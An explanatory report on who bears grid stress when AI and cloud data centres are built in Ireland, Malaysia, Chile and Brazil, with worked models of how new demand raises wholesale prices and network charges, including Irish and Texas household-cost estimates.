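# Who Bears Grid Stress When AI Data Centres Are Built in Energy-Poor Regions

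## What grid stress is, and what is scarce in each host country

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, many of those computers use specialised chips for training, which builds a model in one long computation, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Both kinds of work use electricity and produce heat, and the cooling plant uses more electricity to remove that heat.

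Data centres still use a modest share of the world's electricity. Canal Solar (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, puts their use at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the global total. The research firm Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, up 26% in a year, according to Portal ERP's *Gartner* (2026). But companies build data centres in clusters, and a cluster can be very large relative to the power system of a small or poorer country. The Agency estimates that a modern AI site uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and that the largest now under construction will use as much as 2 million homes.

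Grid stress is a shortage of generation, network capacity or both at the hours or places where people want power. A heatwave, a dry year or a gas crisis can cause it without any data centres, but a large new load makes it worse or brings it forward. The burden may then fall on households through their bills, on a factory that waits years for a connection, on taxpayers, or on the data centre's owner if the host country's rules require it. The host country is the one where the data centre stands, whoever owns it or uses its computing. Most of the evidence comes from Ireland, Malaysia, Chile and Brazil, which differ in wealth, climate, fuel and what they are short of.

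### Energy, capacity and the peak hour

Much of the confusion in public argument about data centres comes from mixing up capacity and energy. Capacity, or power, is the rate at which a plant can produce electricity, or a customer can consume it, at a given moment. It is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the amount produced or consumed over time. *Background Notes*, a technical appendix from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), defines a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, as one kilowatt sustained for an hour, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) as a million kilowatt-hours. A 100 MW data centre running constantly at full power uses 876 GWh in a year.

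Power lines can't store electricity, and batteries and reservoirs can store only a limited amount, so a grid operator has to match supply to demand second by second. The operator uses wind and solar power first, because the fuel is free, and then calls on increasingly expensive plants until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets that hour's wholesale price, which is the price all generators receive from suppliers. Demand varies through the day and the year, and a country needs enough generating capacity to meet its highest level, called peak demand, even though much of that capacity sits idle for months.

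Planners measure a grid's safety by its reserve margin, which is the generating capacity they can rely on at peak demand minus that demand, divided by that demand. Suppose a country has 6,000 MW of reliable capacity and a peak demand of 5,000 MW. Its margin is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. If data centres add 500 MW to the peak and nothing else changes, the margin falls to 500/5,500, about 9%. The failure of one or two large plants on a cold evening could then lead to power cuts. Restoring the 20% margin would take another 600 MW of reliable capacity, 100 MW more than the data centres draw.

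"Reliable" capacity means capacity that planners can count on at peak demand. A solar farm contributes nothing at eight on a winter evening, whatever its rated output, and planners discount it accordingly. At the peak they depend on dispatchable generation, which is plant or storage that can supply power on demand, such as gas turbines, hydro reservoirs or batteries. Even a dispatchable plant can run out of energy while its capacity stays the same. Malaysia's hydro turbines had lost no capacity after the hot August of 2026, but *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the head of the country's Energy Commission told reporters the dams were "at very low levels".

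A grid also needs enough capacity to deliver the power it generates. Transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage, substations step the voltage down, and distribution lines carry the power to homes and shops. Each line and transformer has a limit, and operators keep the flow well below it so that if one line fails, its neighbours can take up the load. When the flow on a line reaches the most that operators allow, the grid is congested. Cheap plants on the sending side then have to reduce output while more expensive ones on the receiving side increase it. A city can run short even in a country that has plenty of power overall, and the national reserve margin does not show this.

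### Why a data centre differs from ordinary growth

Demand usually grows gradually, as families buy air conditioners or electric cars and towns add estates, so the utility can see the trend and strengthen the network bit by bit. A data centre adds its demand as one customer at one substation. *Reporte Sector Eléctrico* (2025), by the Chilean consultancy Systep, describes sites in Chile that can exceed 50 MW, with high and constant demand, and campuses in the largest markets need several hundred. Loads of this size are harder to handle because a company can build a data centre in two or three years, whereas major grid projects in Malaysia typically take five to ten, according to an estimate by the research firm BMI in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026).

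Grid stress also depends on how demand varies over time. Data centres in Ireland used 1,821 GWh in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,991 GWh in the last, according to metered data from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Those figures equal average loads of about 843 MW and 902 MW. Consumption rose every quarter, so growth explains the difference better than the season does. Household demand, by contrast, spikes in winter because of heating and lighting. Data centres' share of annual electricity use therefore overstates their share of demand on a January evening and understates it on a summer night.

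This steady demand can help or hurt the grid. Suppose households added 500 MW to the evening peak. If their average use were 40% of their peak, they would consume about 1,750 GWh a year, while 500 MW of data centres running constantly at full load would consume 4,380 GWh. Both would need roughly the same plants and lines at the peak, but the data centres would buy two and a half times as much energy. If they paid the same charge per unit, they would spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales and lower everyone else's share. This is a good argument where the grid has spare capacity. Where it has none, the utility must build for the new peak, and in the meantime the data centres add load in the off-peak hours when old plants would otherwise be idle or under repair.

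The load is also not perfectly steady in a hot country. The Energy Commission's head, Siti Safinah Salleh, blamed the data centres' extra consumption in August on their cooling systems, AsiaOne reported. Those systems work hardest on the same afternoons as everyone else's air conditioners.

### Four meanings of "energy-poor"

The phrase "energy-poor" covers at least four conditions, and a country can suffer badly from one while it escapes the others.

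The simplest form of grid stress is a home with no grid connection. Hundreds of millions of people live this way, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, but very few in the four main host countries. A second form is too little generation, where homes are connected but power plants cannot meet peak demand, so the utility cuts off districts in turn. Several African countries regularly have this problem. Malaysia does not at present, though its government expects to need much more generating capacity by the early 2030s.

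A third condition is network congestion, which can be as severe in rich countries as in poor ones. Ireland is the clearest case. Households in Dublin have a working electricity supply and incomes well above the world average, but the city's grid has lacked the capacity for another very large customer. Chile and Brazil also have congested networks, because they have good supplies of renewable power far from where people want it.

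The last condition is a bill that people cannot afford, which is what Europeans usually mean by energy poverty. Whether Ireland qualifies depends on the measure. *Irish electricity prices reflect several key trends*, from Dublin's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), uses Eurostat data to rank household prices in 2024. Irish prices were the highest in Europe before taxes, levies and government credits, the eighth highest after them, and the fifteenth highest, close to the EU average, once the researchers adjusted for purchasing power. They caution that this last adjustment may overcompensate, because electricity prices are themselves part of the cost of living. Incomes are lower in Chile and Brazil, so a bill that would be ordinary in Europe takes a larger share of them.

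### How large the data centre load is, and what runs short

Ireland has the best data. According to the CSO, data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, an average of about 875 MW. That was 23% of all metered electricity, up from 1,240 GWh and 5% in 2015. Consumption by all other customers rose 8% over the decade, from 23,360 to 25,324 GWh, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the country's growth in consumption. Homes used 28% of metered electricity in 2025.

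Data centres' electricity use is difficult to count because meters do not record what a building is for and there is no agreed definition of a data centre. The statisticians searched about 2.6 million meters for the names of known operators and checked every meter above one GWh a year. FactCheckNI (2026), a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, adds that electricity a site generates for itself does not pass through the meter. These gaps probably matter little, since a small number of sites use most of the electricity. FactCheckNI could find no country with a higher share than Ireland. It cites a ranking by the International Data Center Authority that puts Ireland first at 21% (a figure for 2023), followed by Singapore at 19.5% and Lithuania at 11.1%, though the full list behind the ranking is not public. The system operator for Great Britain estimates the share there at about 2.5%.

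The location of Ireland's data centres matters more for grid stress than their share of national electricity demand. Dublin hosts 97% of them, according to an estimate from the market-data firm ICIS quoted by FactCheckNI, whereas London, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam each host between 30% and 45% of their countries' data centres. This concentrates a nationally large load on one city's substations, and for about three years the Dublin area had a de facto moratorium on new data centre connections. Generating capacity has also been tight. According to ESRI research, the state had to procure emergency plant, which consumers paid for through higher network charges in 2022 and 2023, and Ireland has been less able than many countries to move away from gas.

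Data centres' most quoted share of Malaysia's total electricity consumption is 9.28%. *Data centres and prolonged heat are pushing Malaysia’s power demand higher*, published by Eco-Business, attributes the figure to the country's Energy Commission. AsiaOne, which gives it as 9.3%, explained that it was a record for the second week of August 2026, when the weather was unusually hot, and that the average for the year so far was 7%. The 7% average is therefore the better figure to compare with Ireland's 23% for a whole year, though the sector is growing so fast that the average will soon be out of date.

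Malaysia's peak electricity demand is above 21 GW. In November 2026 the energy ministry forecast demand of 22.5 GW in 2027 and 49.8 GW in 2050, with data centres' share rising from 11% to 21% (*Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, The Straits Times, 2026). The headline attributes the doubling to data centres, but if those shares apply to those gigawatts, data centres would grow from about 2.5 GW to about 10.5 GW, less than a third of the total increase. The Energy Commission projects a faster rise in their share, to as much as 31% of demand in Peninsular Malaysia by 2035. The peninsula has most of the country's population and the data centre hub of Johor, while the states of Sabah and Sarawak are on Borneo.

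Malaysia appears to have enough power for the next two years, but supply may tighten after that. In the note Xinhua reported, BMI expects 33.3 GW of thermal capacity in 2028, nearly 50% more than the ministry's demand figure for 2027. Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reported an assurance that supply would be sufficient for the next two years, and an industry consultant told AsiaOne that grid planners had allowed for the surge. However, no new gas plant will open in 2026 or 2027, the country plans to close its last coal plant by 2044, and the economy minister says it must add 9 GW of gas capacity by 2032. BMI expects a net addition of only 3 GW of thermal capacity between 2029 and 2031. It forecasts that new data centres in Johor will need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, or 18% of the peninsula's supply, up from 6% in 2026. This growth alone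 would absorb more than 90% of the extra electricity that the peninsula's plants produce, and the peninsula has little access to Sarawak's hydropower. BMI thinks that substations and lines around the data centre hubs could be a tighter limit than generating capacity.

Chile's difficulty is moving electricity over long distances, and it has no such shortage of generation in prospect. The best sun is in the northern desert and good wind is in the south, but the data centres are around Santiago in the middle, far from the plants, as Systep observed. Solar and wind supplied nearly 38% of the country's electricity in 2025, according to Strategic Energy's *Chile sets new solar and wind power record in 2025 electricity mix* (2026). Ministerio de Energía's *Informe Preliminar PELP 2028-2032* (2026), a draft of the state's long-term energy plan, models five scenarios with different rates of economic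 growth and different costs. In all five, Chile needs at least 1,750 MVA (roughly, megawatts) of extra capacity on the 500-kilovolt corridor that brings southern wind power towards Santiago, and some smaller lines must expand to as much as six times their present size, so the need does not depend on any particular guess about data centres.

The Chilean plan has no separate sector for data centres. Its demand model divides consumption among transport, industry, mining, homes, and commercial and public services. The national grid coordinator does name data centres as a new driver of demand up to 2045, alongside desalination and green hydrogen, according to Semanario Local, a Chilean weekly. The closest thing to a measurement of their current load is a commercial figure. A commentary in BNamericas' *Data centers and energy* put the capacity of the Santiago region at 341.6 MW once four projects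 due in 2026 are running, nearly four times the 2021 level. Running at full load all year, that capacity would use 3 TWh, perhaps 3% or 4% of the country's electricity, but few sites run at full load. Mining companies still use far more. One project alone, to keep the El Abra copper mine in operation, would draw 565 MW, according to the list in Systep's *Reporte Sector Eléctrico* (2026). Mining companies and data centre operators will be asking for new transmission in the same years.

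For Brazil, too, the available estimate of data centres' share of electricity consumption comes from the industry. Brasscom, the association of technology companies, puts it at 1.7% for 2024 in Intelligent CIO LATAM, but its own energy figures, 8.2 TWh out of 650.4 TWh, give 1.3%. Either share is small. GESEL, a study group on the electricity sector at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, sees a low risk that Brazil will run short of renewable generation. GESEL (2025) argues for efficiency rules that would limit data centres' maximum demand and so make the grid easier to plan. Brazil's electricity is in surplus at some times and scarce at others. Since the start of 2025 the country has discarded 17.2% of its potential solar and wind output because the system could not carry or use it, but in the evening, when solar output stops and people are at home, it relies on its reservoirs and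 on gas.

None of the four countries separates AI from other computing in its electricity figures, and the Irish method could not, since it identifies buildings rather than the work done inside them. Gartner forecasts, in Portal ERP, that servers designed for AI will use nearly a third of data centre power worldwide. For Ireland, the dates allow a rough inference. Data centres there already used 5,273 GWh in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. More than two-thirds of the 2025 load was therefore in place before the AI boom, serving ordinary cloud computing such as email, film streaming and company databases, though some of those sites may have switched to AI since. AI probably accounts for a larger share in Malaysia, where much of the construction is more recent. A substation carries both loads in the same way, so evidence about cloud data centres is good evidence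 about grid stress, but it would be a mistake to attribute Ireland's 23% to AI.

The table compares the four countries. Its price entries for Malaysia, Chile and Brazil are broad judgements. In the table, a captive customer, usually a household, must buy from the local utility at a regulated price, while a free-market customer is a large user who may contract directly with generators.

| | Ireland | Malaysia | Chile | Brazil |
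|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market structure | One wholesale market with Northern Ireland; suppliers compete for households | One dominant utility on the peninsula; regulated tariffs | Captive customers on regulated prices; free-market customers contract with generators | Captive customers on regulated prices; free-market customers contract with generators |
| Main fuels | Gas and wind | Gas and coal | Solar, wind, hydro, coal and gas | Hydro, then wind and solar, with gas in reserve |
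| Data centre share of electricity | 23% in 2025 ; CSO | 7% on average in 2026, 9.3% in the record week; AsiaOne | No official share; perhaps 3–4% at most | 1.3% to 1.7% in 2024, on industry figures |
| Household price level | Highest in Europe before taxes and credits in 2024; near the EU average by purchasing power | Low; the government controls it | High for the region | Moderate in dollars, heavy against incomes |
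| What is scarce | Network capacity around Dublin; reserve plant on still winter evenings | Substations and lines in Johor now; new gas plant towards 2030 | Transmission to Santiago from north and south | Transmission, and capacity in the evening |

The Malaysian entry for market structure may soon be out of date. The government plans to create a separate wholesale electricity market for very large users, including data centres, by 2029 or 2030, partly to safeguard supply for households and factories (Zulkifli, 2026, *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*).

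### The routes by which the strain reaches people

Few people ever see grid stress as such. It reaches them by one of six routes, and sometimes by several together:

- The wholesale price goes up. When a new load brings a dearer plant into use, every buyer in that hour pays more, including buyers who have used no more than before.
- Network charges go up. These are the part of the bill that pays for transmission and distribution lines, and a utility that builds for one large customer may recover the cost from all of them.
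- Levies or taxes go up, to pay for emergency plants, subsidies and similar costs that a government has decided to share out.
- Other customers wait. Once a substation is full, a housing estate, a factory or a wind farm has to stand in line until the utility enlarges it.
- The power goes off. If demand still exceeds supply at the peak, the operator has to disconnect someone, and the rules on who goes first matter a great deal.
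- Other uses lose out. Gas, clean power or space on a line that serves a data centre cannot also serve a copper mine, an electric bus depot or a family replacing its gas boiler, and this cost appears on nobody's bill.

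## How new demand raises the wholesale price that households pay

A data centre's demand raises the wholesale price of electricity because of the order in which the grid operator calls on power plants. Household bills don't list this increase separately.

In an island system with plenty of wind and gas, something like Ireland's, homes, shops and factories might use 3,000 MW at three in the morning, while wind farms can produce 3,300 MW in a gale. Wind alone meets the demand, and the price falls close to zero. Adding 900 MW of data centres, roughly the Irish average in 2025, raises demand to 3,900 MW, so the operator starts gas plants to cover the 600 MW that wind cannot. If those plants need €100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), every MWh sold in that hour costs €100, including the 3,300 from wind farms, whose own costs have not changed. Homes that use 1,000 MWh in that hour pay €100,000 for power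 that would otherwise have cost them next to nothing.

On a windless January evening, gas sets the price with or without the data centres, but their extra 900 MW brings in an older, less efficient gas plant and raises the price from €100 to perhaps €120 per MWh. On a mild afternoon, when several similar gas plants are available, the same load may not change the price at all. The effect over a year is the sum of the effects in each hour. Because data centres run all night, they also turn cheap, windy hours into hours when gas sets the price, which a factory that closes at night would not do.

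How quickly a rise in wholesale prices reaches households depends on the market. Irish suppliers buy much of their power ahead of time, so bills rise later and more gradually. Peninsular Malaysia has no such wholesale market yet. When more expensive plants run there, the utility's costs rise, and the government has to choose between higher tariffs and a subsidy. Captive customers in Chile and Brazil pay regulated prices that follow generation costs with a delay. The argument that new demand raises household bills through wholesale prices therefore applies most directly to Ireland and Texas, which also have the best estimates.

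### A model with fixed and then growing capacity

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, model a power system with one type of plant. A unit of electricity costs a constant amount c to produce until the plants are full, and a unit of capacity costs r to build and maintain. They treat households and local businesses as a single group, whose willingness to pay falls in a straight line as it uses more: price = a − bq, where q is the amount used. The capacity that serves this group best is (a − c − r)/b. If the country builds that much, the plants run full and the price is c + r, which just covers the costs.

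The two economists give only the algebra, so the numbers here are an illustration. With a = 280, b = 2, c = 50 and r = 30, capacity is (280 − 80)/2 = 100 units and the price is 80. Households (shorthand for the whole group) pay 8,000 for them.

Now a data centre arrives whose demand is price = 140 − 4Q. It would pay nearly 140 for its first unit and less for each one after that. Nobody can build a plant in the short run, so households and the data centre have to share 100 units. They buy in the same market and pay the same price, so 280 − 2q = 140 − 4Q, with q + Q = 100. The data centre takes 10 units, households keep 90, and the price is 100. Households now pay 9,000 in total.

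In the long run capacity can grow. At a price of 80 the data centre buys 15 units, because 140 − 4 × 15 = 80, so capacity has to rise to 115. If the data centre pays the full cost of those 15 units, the price returns to 80 and households are as well off as before.

| | Before the data centre | Capacity fixed at 100 | Capacity grows to 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Units households use | 100 | 90 | 100 |
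| Households pay | 8,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Units the data centre uses | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Data centre pays | 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Generators' profit above cost | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Most of what households lose in the shortage goes to the generators. Households pay 20 more on each of 90 units, or 1,800 in total, and give up ten units that together were worth about 100 more to them than they cost. The data centre gains 200. The country as a whole gains 300, so an economist who looked only at the total would approve, even though households are 1,900 worse off.

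How much the price rises depends on how easily households can cut back. Suppose their demand curve were price = 480 − 4q, which also gives 100 units at a price of 80 but is steeper, as it would be for people who use electricity mainly for heating and cooking. The data centre then gets only 7.5 units, but the price still rises to 110 and households pay 10,175 for 92.5 units.

The price returns to its old level in the last column only under the assumption that new plants cost the same as old ones. If a unit from a new plant costs 90, investors stop building when the price falls to 90, and everyone in the market pays that price. Households then pay 8,550 for 95 units. To restore the old price, the data centre would have to bring its own plant or cover the higher cost under a separate contract.

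Another assumption flatters the short run. Crampes and Estache count only the share of the data centre's value that stays in the host country, and they let that share determine what it will pay for power. An actual owner bids on the whole value, wherever the profits go. If 140 − 4Q stood for half the value, and the owner had no costs besides electricity, the real bids would follow 280 − 8Q. The data centre would take 20 units and push the price to 120. Crampes and Estache do conclude that a regulator should sometimes turn a data centre away. One reason is that too little of its value stays at home. Another, at the opposite extreme, is that it values power so highly that the optimum on paper leaves nothing for anyone else; in the example, that happens once the first unit is worth 680 to it. (They also model a data centre that bargains privately over its price, which is a matter of special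 contracts.)

The owners of existing plants may have little reason to build the extra 15 units. A company that owned all 100 existing units would earn 2,000 above its costs during the shortage and nothing once capacity reached 115. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) study this problem in *AI for AI*, using figures chosen to resemble Texas. Wholesale power starts at $30 per MWh. Ordinary customers use 55 GW, growing 3% a year, and data centres use 8 GW, growing by 6 GW a year. If nobody builds, the price doubles to about $60 in ten years, and if supply grows fast enough, it falls. But each completed plant lowers the price that the owner's other plants receive, and construction is slow, costly and hard to reverse, so an investor who maximises revenue may stop building while demand is still rising.

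Their estimate that the price would double is probably too low if supply doesn't grow at all. They assume that ordinary customers stop using electricity altogether once the average wholesale price reaches $70, and by their formulas those customers use less than half as much after ten years as at the start. Homes don't cut back that sharply, and less flexible demand would mean more consumption and a higher price.

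### What Irish households may have paid

Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, estimated the effect for Ireland in *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026). The study was commissioned by Friends of the Earth Ireland, which wants a moratorium on new data centres, and the European campaign network Beyond Fossil Fuels. Fearon used hourly data for 2015 to 2023, according to a notice also titled *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026) from CUSP, a research centre where he is a fellow. The demand figures came from EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, and the wholesale prices from the association of European grid operators.

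Fearon's method, residual demand modelling, starts with the demand left for other plants after wind and solar farms have run. The modeller relates this demand to the price in each hour to estimate the supply curve, without needing to know each plant's costs. Subtracting the data centres' load then gives an estimate of the price without them. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* quotes Fearon's comparison of their load to "a rising floor" under everyone else's demand. This load pushes total demand above the available wind more often, so gas sets the price more often.

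He estimates that households paid €715 million more over the nine years, or about €360 each. The worst year was 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised gas prices and data centres added 8.5% to household bills. The poorest households paid €209 extra between 2021 and 2023.

The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain*, an opinion piece by the data centre campaigner at Friends of the Earth Ireland, gives the same €715 million total but an average of €263 per household rather than €360, which looks like a mistake. Dividing the total by €263 gives 2.7 million households, more than the 2.6 million electricity meters of every kind in the country. Dividing it by €360 gives just under 2 million, which is about right, and Fearon's own summary also gives €360. The headline of Wilson (2026), *Data centres adding €360 to the average person's bills*, also looks like a mistake, since the estimate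 is per household.

Spread over nine years, €360 is €40 a year. By a rough calculation, that is a little under one cent per kilowatt-hour, assuming homes used about as much electricity each year as they did in 2025. Shops and factories buy in the same wholesale market and would have faced the same rise, but the €715 million covers only homes.

For 2025 to 2034, Fearon repeated the exercise with EirGrid's low, medium and high forecasts of data centre demand. Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade* reports results of €295, €461 and €644 per household. Because future hourly prices are unknown, he based them on past patterns, and he simulated another energy crisis by applying the wholesale conditions of 2022, according to a note in Beyond Fossil Fuels' *As Europe bets on AI and data centres, Ireland shows the risk* (2026). A crisis raises the highest total from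 €1.43 billion to €1.6 billion. These figures are much less certain than the historical ones because they combine a demand forecast, a building forecast and prices based on past years.

The historical estimate compares the real Ireland with one that has no data centres but the same power system, which is the fixed-capacity case in the model of Crampes and Estache. This comparison is fair over a few months, but over nine years investors respond to demand. Without data centres, they would probably have built somewhat fewer wind farms and gas plants, so the price would have been higher than the estimate assumes and the true effect of the data centres smaller. Friends of the Earth Ireland answers that data centres have absorbed almost all the new renewable capacity of recent years, but this answers the objection only if most of those wind farms would have been built anyway.

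A higher wholesale price mostly moves money from customers to generators, as with the 1,800 in the worked example, and the state owns some Irish generators. Beyond Fossil Fuels therefore goes further than the evidence when it writes that data centres "drained" €715 million from the Irish economy, though part of that sum did leave the country to pay for imported gas. Households also got a little back through support contracts that Ireland introduced in 2019. Under these contracts, renewable generators hand money back when market prices are high, and ESRI puts the resulting credit on household bills at €89 in 2022/23. Any rise that data centres caused in the wholesale price would have made that credit larger.

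Fearon presents this as a modelling exercise, and RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households* notes his caveat that the findings rest on assumptions. When an opposition member raised the report in parliament the same day, Simon Harris, the finance minister and deputy prime minister, replied with figures for jobs and tax revenue. He offered no alternative estimate of the price effect in the exchange RTÉ reports.

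Northern Ireland hosts few data centres but shares a single wholesale market with the Republic of Ireland, so its households may be paying for load across the border. FactCheckNI asked Northern Ireland's Utility Regulator whether they were. The regulator agreed that more demand may bring in higher-cost plants more often. But it added that demand can also push prices down, since a larger load can use more of the wind, and that gas and carbon prices, plant failures, imports and weather all affect prices at the same time. It said it was "challenging to isolate and quantify" the effect of any one of them.

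Isolating the cause of a price change is difficult, which is why researchers use models. The claim that data centres push prices down is harder to accept as it stands. A data centre that uses wind power the operator would otherwise have switched off does not change the price in that hour. It lowers the price only if its demand leads someone to build a wind farm that would not otherwise have existed, and that takes years.

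ESRI's research seems at first to suggest that high Irish electricity prices have causes other than data centres. It found that the prices track the price of natural gas, and that recent increases in network costs were small compared with the rise in fuel costs. Muireann Lynch, one of the researchers, said in RTÉ's *Irish electricity prices eighth highest in Europe in 2024* that Ireland's reliance on gas seems to explain a large part of its high prices. She added that weak competition among suppliers might explain some of the rest, but the data are not sufficient to tell.

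Gas prices and data centres multiply each other's effect. Suppose gas sets the price in 70% of hours without data centres and in 80% with them, and that power costs €20 per MWh in the remaining hours. When gas plants charge €80 per MWh, data centres raise the average price by €6, from €62 to €68. When a war pushes the gas plants' price to €250, the same ten-point increase in gas hours adds €23, taking the average from €181 to €204. A plot of Irish prices over time will mostly show the gas price, which moves the average by well over €100 in this example. Data centres have a much smaller effect, which is largest when gas is expensive. Fearon's result for 2022 fits this pattern.

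### A Texas grid that is free to expand

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, allow for new construction, which Fearon's method leaves out. They collected 371 data centre projects in Texas, some running but most only announced, with a combined demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. They placed each project at its reported location on a simplified map of the state's grid with 182 connection points. The data centres add 33 to 38 GW in every hour to an existing load that varies between about 35 and 85 GW.

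A computer model then chose the cheapest mix of new gas plants, wind, solar, batteries and transmission lines to supply all customers. It simulated the grid in three-hour steps from May to October, and the researchers repeated the run with the demand and weather of each year from 2019 to 2023. For the household figure, they used the 2023 weather and took the wholesale part from this model. They estimated the transmission cost with a second model, a synthetic grid of 2,751 points on which they tested the failure of any single line.

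Household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, which would add $16.40 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The wholesale price, which rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, accounts for 68% of the increase. Regulated charges for new lines account for the other 32%.

New transmission lines and transformers cost $32.42 billion to build, or $2.719 billion a year over 40 years at 8%. Texas divides such costs according to how much each customer uses at the highest peak of each summer month from June to September. The study's figures imply a system peak of about 119 GW with the data centres included, so customers pay about $22,800 a year for each megawatt of peak demand. A household's demand at the peak is about twice its average, so it pays about $45,600 a year for each megawatt of average use, which is $5.20 per MWh, or 0.52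 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre with steady demand pays about half as much per unit. If the data centres drop out of the calculation, the same cost falls on about 83 GW and the household's share rises to 0.747 cents, which brings the total increase to 1.87 cents even though wholesale prices do not change.

Changing where companies may build gas plants has a bigger effect. In the main case, gas plants can go only where Texas already has some, so 35% of the data centre load cannot have a new one on site. When the researchers let developers build gas plants beside every data centre, the increase drops from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Nearly all of the saving is in the wholesale part, which falls from 1.124 to 0.463 cents, while the transmission part barely changes. The result depends on local plants costing no more than others. With a 50% cost premium, the model builds almost as much transmission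 as in the main case.

Location affects supply too. The researchers modelled 5 GW of new demand at each of six places. With no new lines or plants, the grid failed to deliver 34.5 GWh over the season when the demand was around Houston, and 18,700 GWh when it was at Childress, in the thinly populated north-west. When lines and plants could expand, the grid served every site in full, and the average wholesale price rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh, depending on the site. A household therefore pays about as much for a distant data centre as for a nearby one.

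In the model of Crampes and Estache, the price returns to its old level because the system begins in balance, with a price that already covers the cost of a new plant. Texas in 2023 began with spare capacity and a price too low to cover that cost, so when data centres use up the spare capacity, the price has to rise until it does. The researchers' sensitivity tests support this explanation. With only a quarter of the announced load, or about 10 GW, the wholesale increase is still 0.67 cents, about 60% of the 1.12 cents for the full load. Developers will surely abandon many of the projects, but that is not a reason to dismiss the result.

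The direction of the estimate is more reliable than its exact size. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five weather years and depends heavily on how the researchers treat shortages. In their model, new plants recover much of their cost in the few hours when the price exceeds $5,000 per MWh, the legal limit on offers in Texas. The researchers capped prices at that limit before calculating what households pay, so the calculated bills leave out part of the cost of new plants. When they instead used Texas's actual rule, which pays generators extra as reserves run low, the wholesale part alone was between 2.34 and 2.89 cents in the 2019 to 2022 weather years. In 2023 it was only 0.81 cents, because under that rule the price without data centres was already higher that year.

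Some choices have the opposite effect. About 8 GW of the 38.9 GW was already operating, so some of it is probably counted in historical demand too. Excluding that 8 GW lowers the wholesale part to 0.77 cents. The two models also give different costs for new transmission, $0.14 billion a year in the first and $2.719 billion in the second. Wholesale prices were not recalculated with the higher cost, which might have led the first model to build fewer lines and more local plants. Even with the higher cost, serving the load is cheaper when lines can expand. It costs about $7 billion a year, or $4.54 billion with the lower transmission estimate, against $16.7 billion with generation and batteries alone.

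The model's average price for the summer of 2021 was $37.50, close to the actual $37.00. It did much worse day by day, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. It assumes perfect foresight and no plant breakdowns, and it leaves out the winter, when Texas had its worst blackout. Zhou and colleagues describe the results as modelled impacts, not forecasts of anyone's bill. They add that companies selling power at fixed prices would absorb the rise at first, so households would feel it when they renewed their contracts.

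### Why American prices fell where demand grew

Energy UK, the trade association of British energy companies, counters in its *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) that new demand spreads "non-commodity costs", the rest of the bill such as lines and levies, over more units. The saving can outweigh a small rise in the wholesale price.

The history of American prices lends this some support. The consultancy Brattle (2025) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, studied retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2024. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. A regression that related each state's price change to several possible causes showed the same pattern. Prices fell in 31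 states and rose in 17, according to R Street Institute's *Study brings light to heated discussion over rising electricity bills*. Slides by Berkeley Lab and Brattle list the reasons prices rose where they did, "none of which are load growth".

Berkeley Lab and Brattle (2026) use records of real bills, which neither Fearon nor Zhou and colleagues have, but they answer a slightly different question because the fall they find is in the average price across all customers. Household prices rose 27%, to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and commercial prices rose 19%, to 12.8 cents, as Utility Dive reported. The R Street Institute notes that the household rate rose somewhat even after inflation. The average can fall when customers who pay less use a larger share of the electricity. If homes and businesses each buy 100 units at those prices, the average is 14.65 cents. If business use then grows by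 half, the average drops to 14.28 cents, though neither price has changed. Low prices may also attract new demand rather than result from it, since companies with large power bills look for states where electricity is cheap and plentiful. Berkeley Lab and Brattle say that their study is not definitive and deals with general trends.

Other researchers do find a wholesale effect in the same period. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which data centres raised American wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average between 2021 and 2025, and by more near the big clusters. Crampes and Estache cite a study of Virginia, which has the largest cluster, that found a rise of about 7% between 2015 and 2024. Rises of this size can easily go unnoticed in average retail prices. If wholesale power makes up 40% of a bill, a 4% rise in the wholesale price adds 1.6% to the bill,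 which a modest saving on network costs would cancel.

Spare capacity is the most likely reason why all these findings can be true together. Suppose a system sells 1,000 units a year, wholesale power costs 50 per unit, and the network has a fixed cost of 50,000 a year, or another 50 per unit. Customers pay 100 per unit. A data centre then adds a steady load of 100 units. If idle plants can serve it at the same cost, wholesale power stays at 50, the network cost per unit falls to 45.5, and customers pay 95.5. If the plants are already busy and the wholesale price rises to 60, customers pay 105.5. Customers gain if the wholesale price rises by less than 4.5 and lose if it rises by more, before counting the cost of any new lines.

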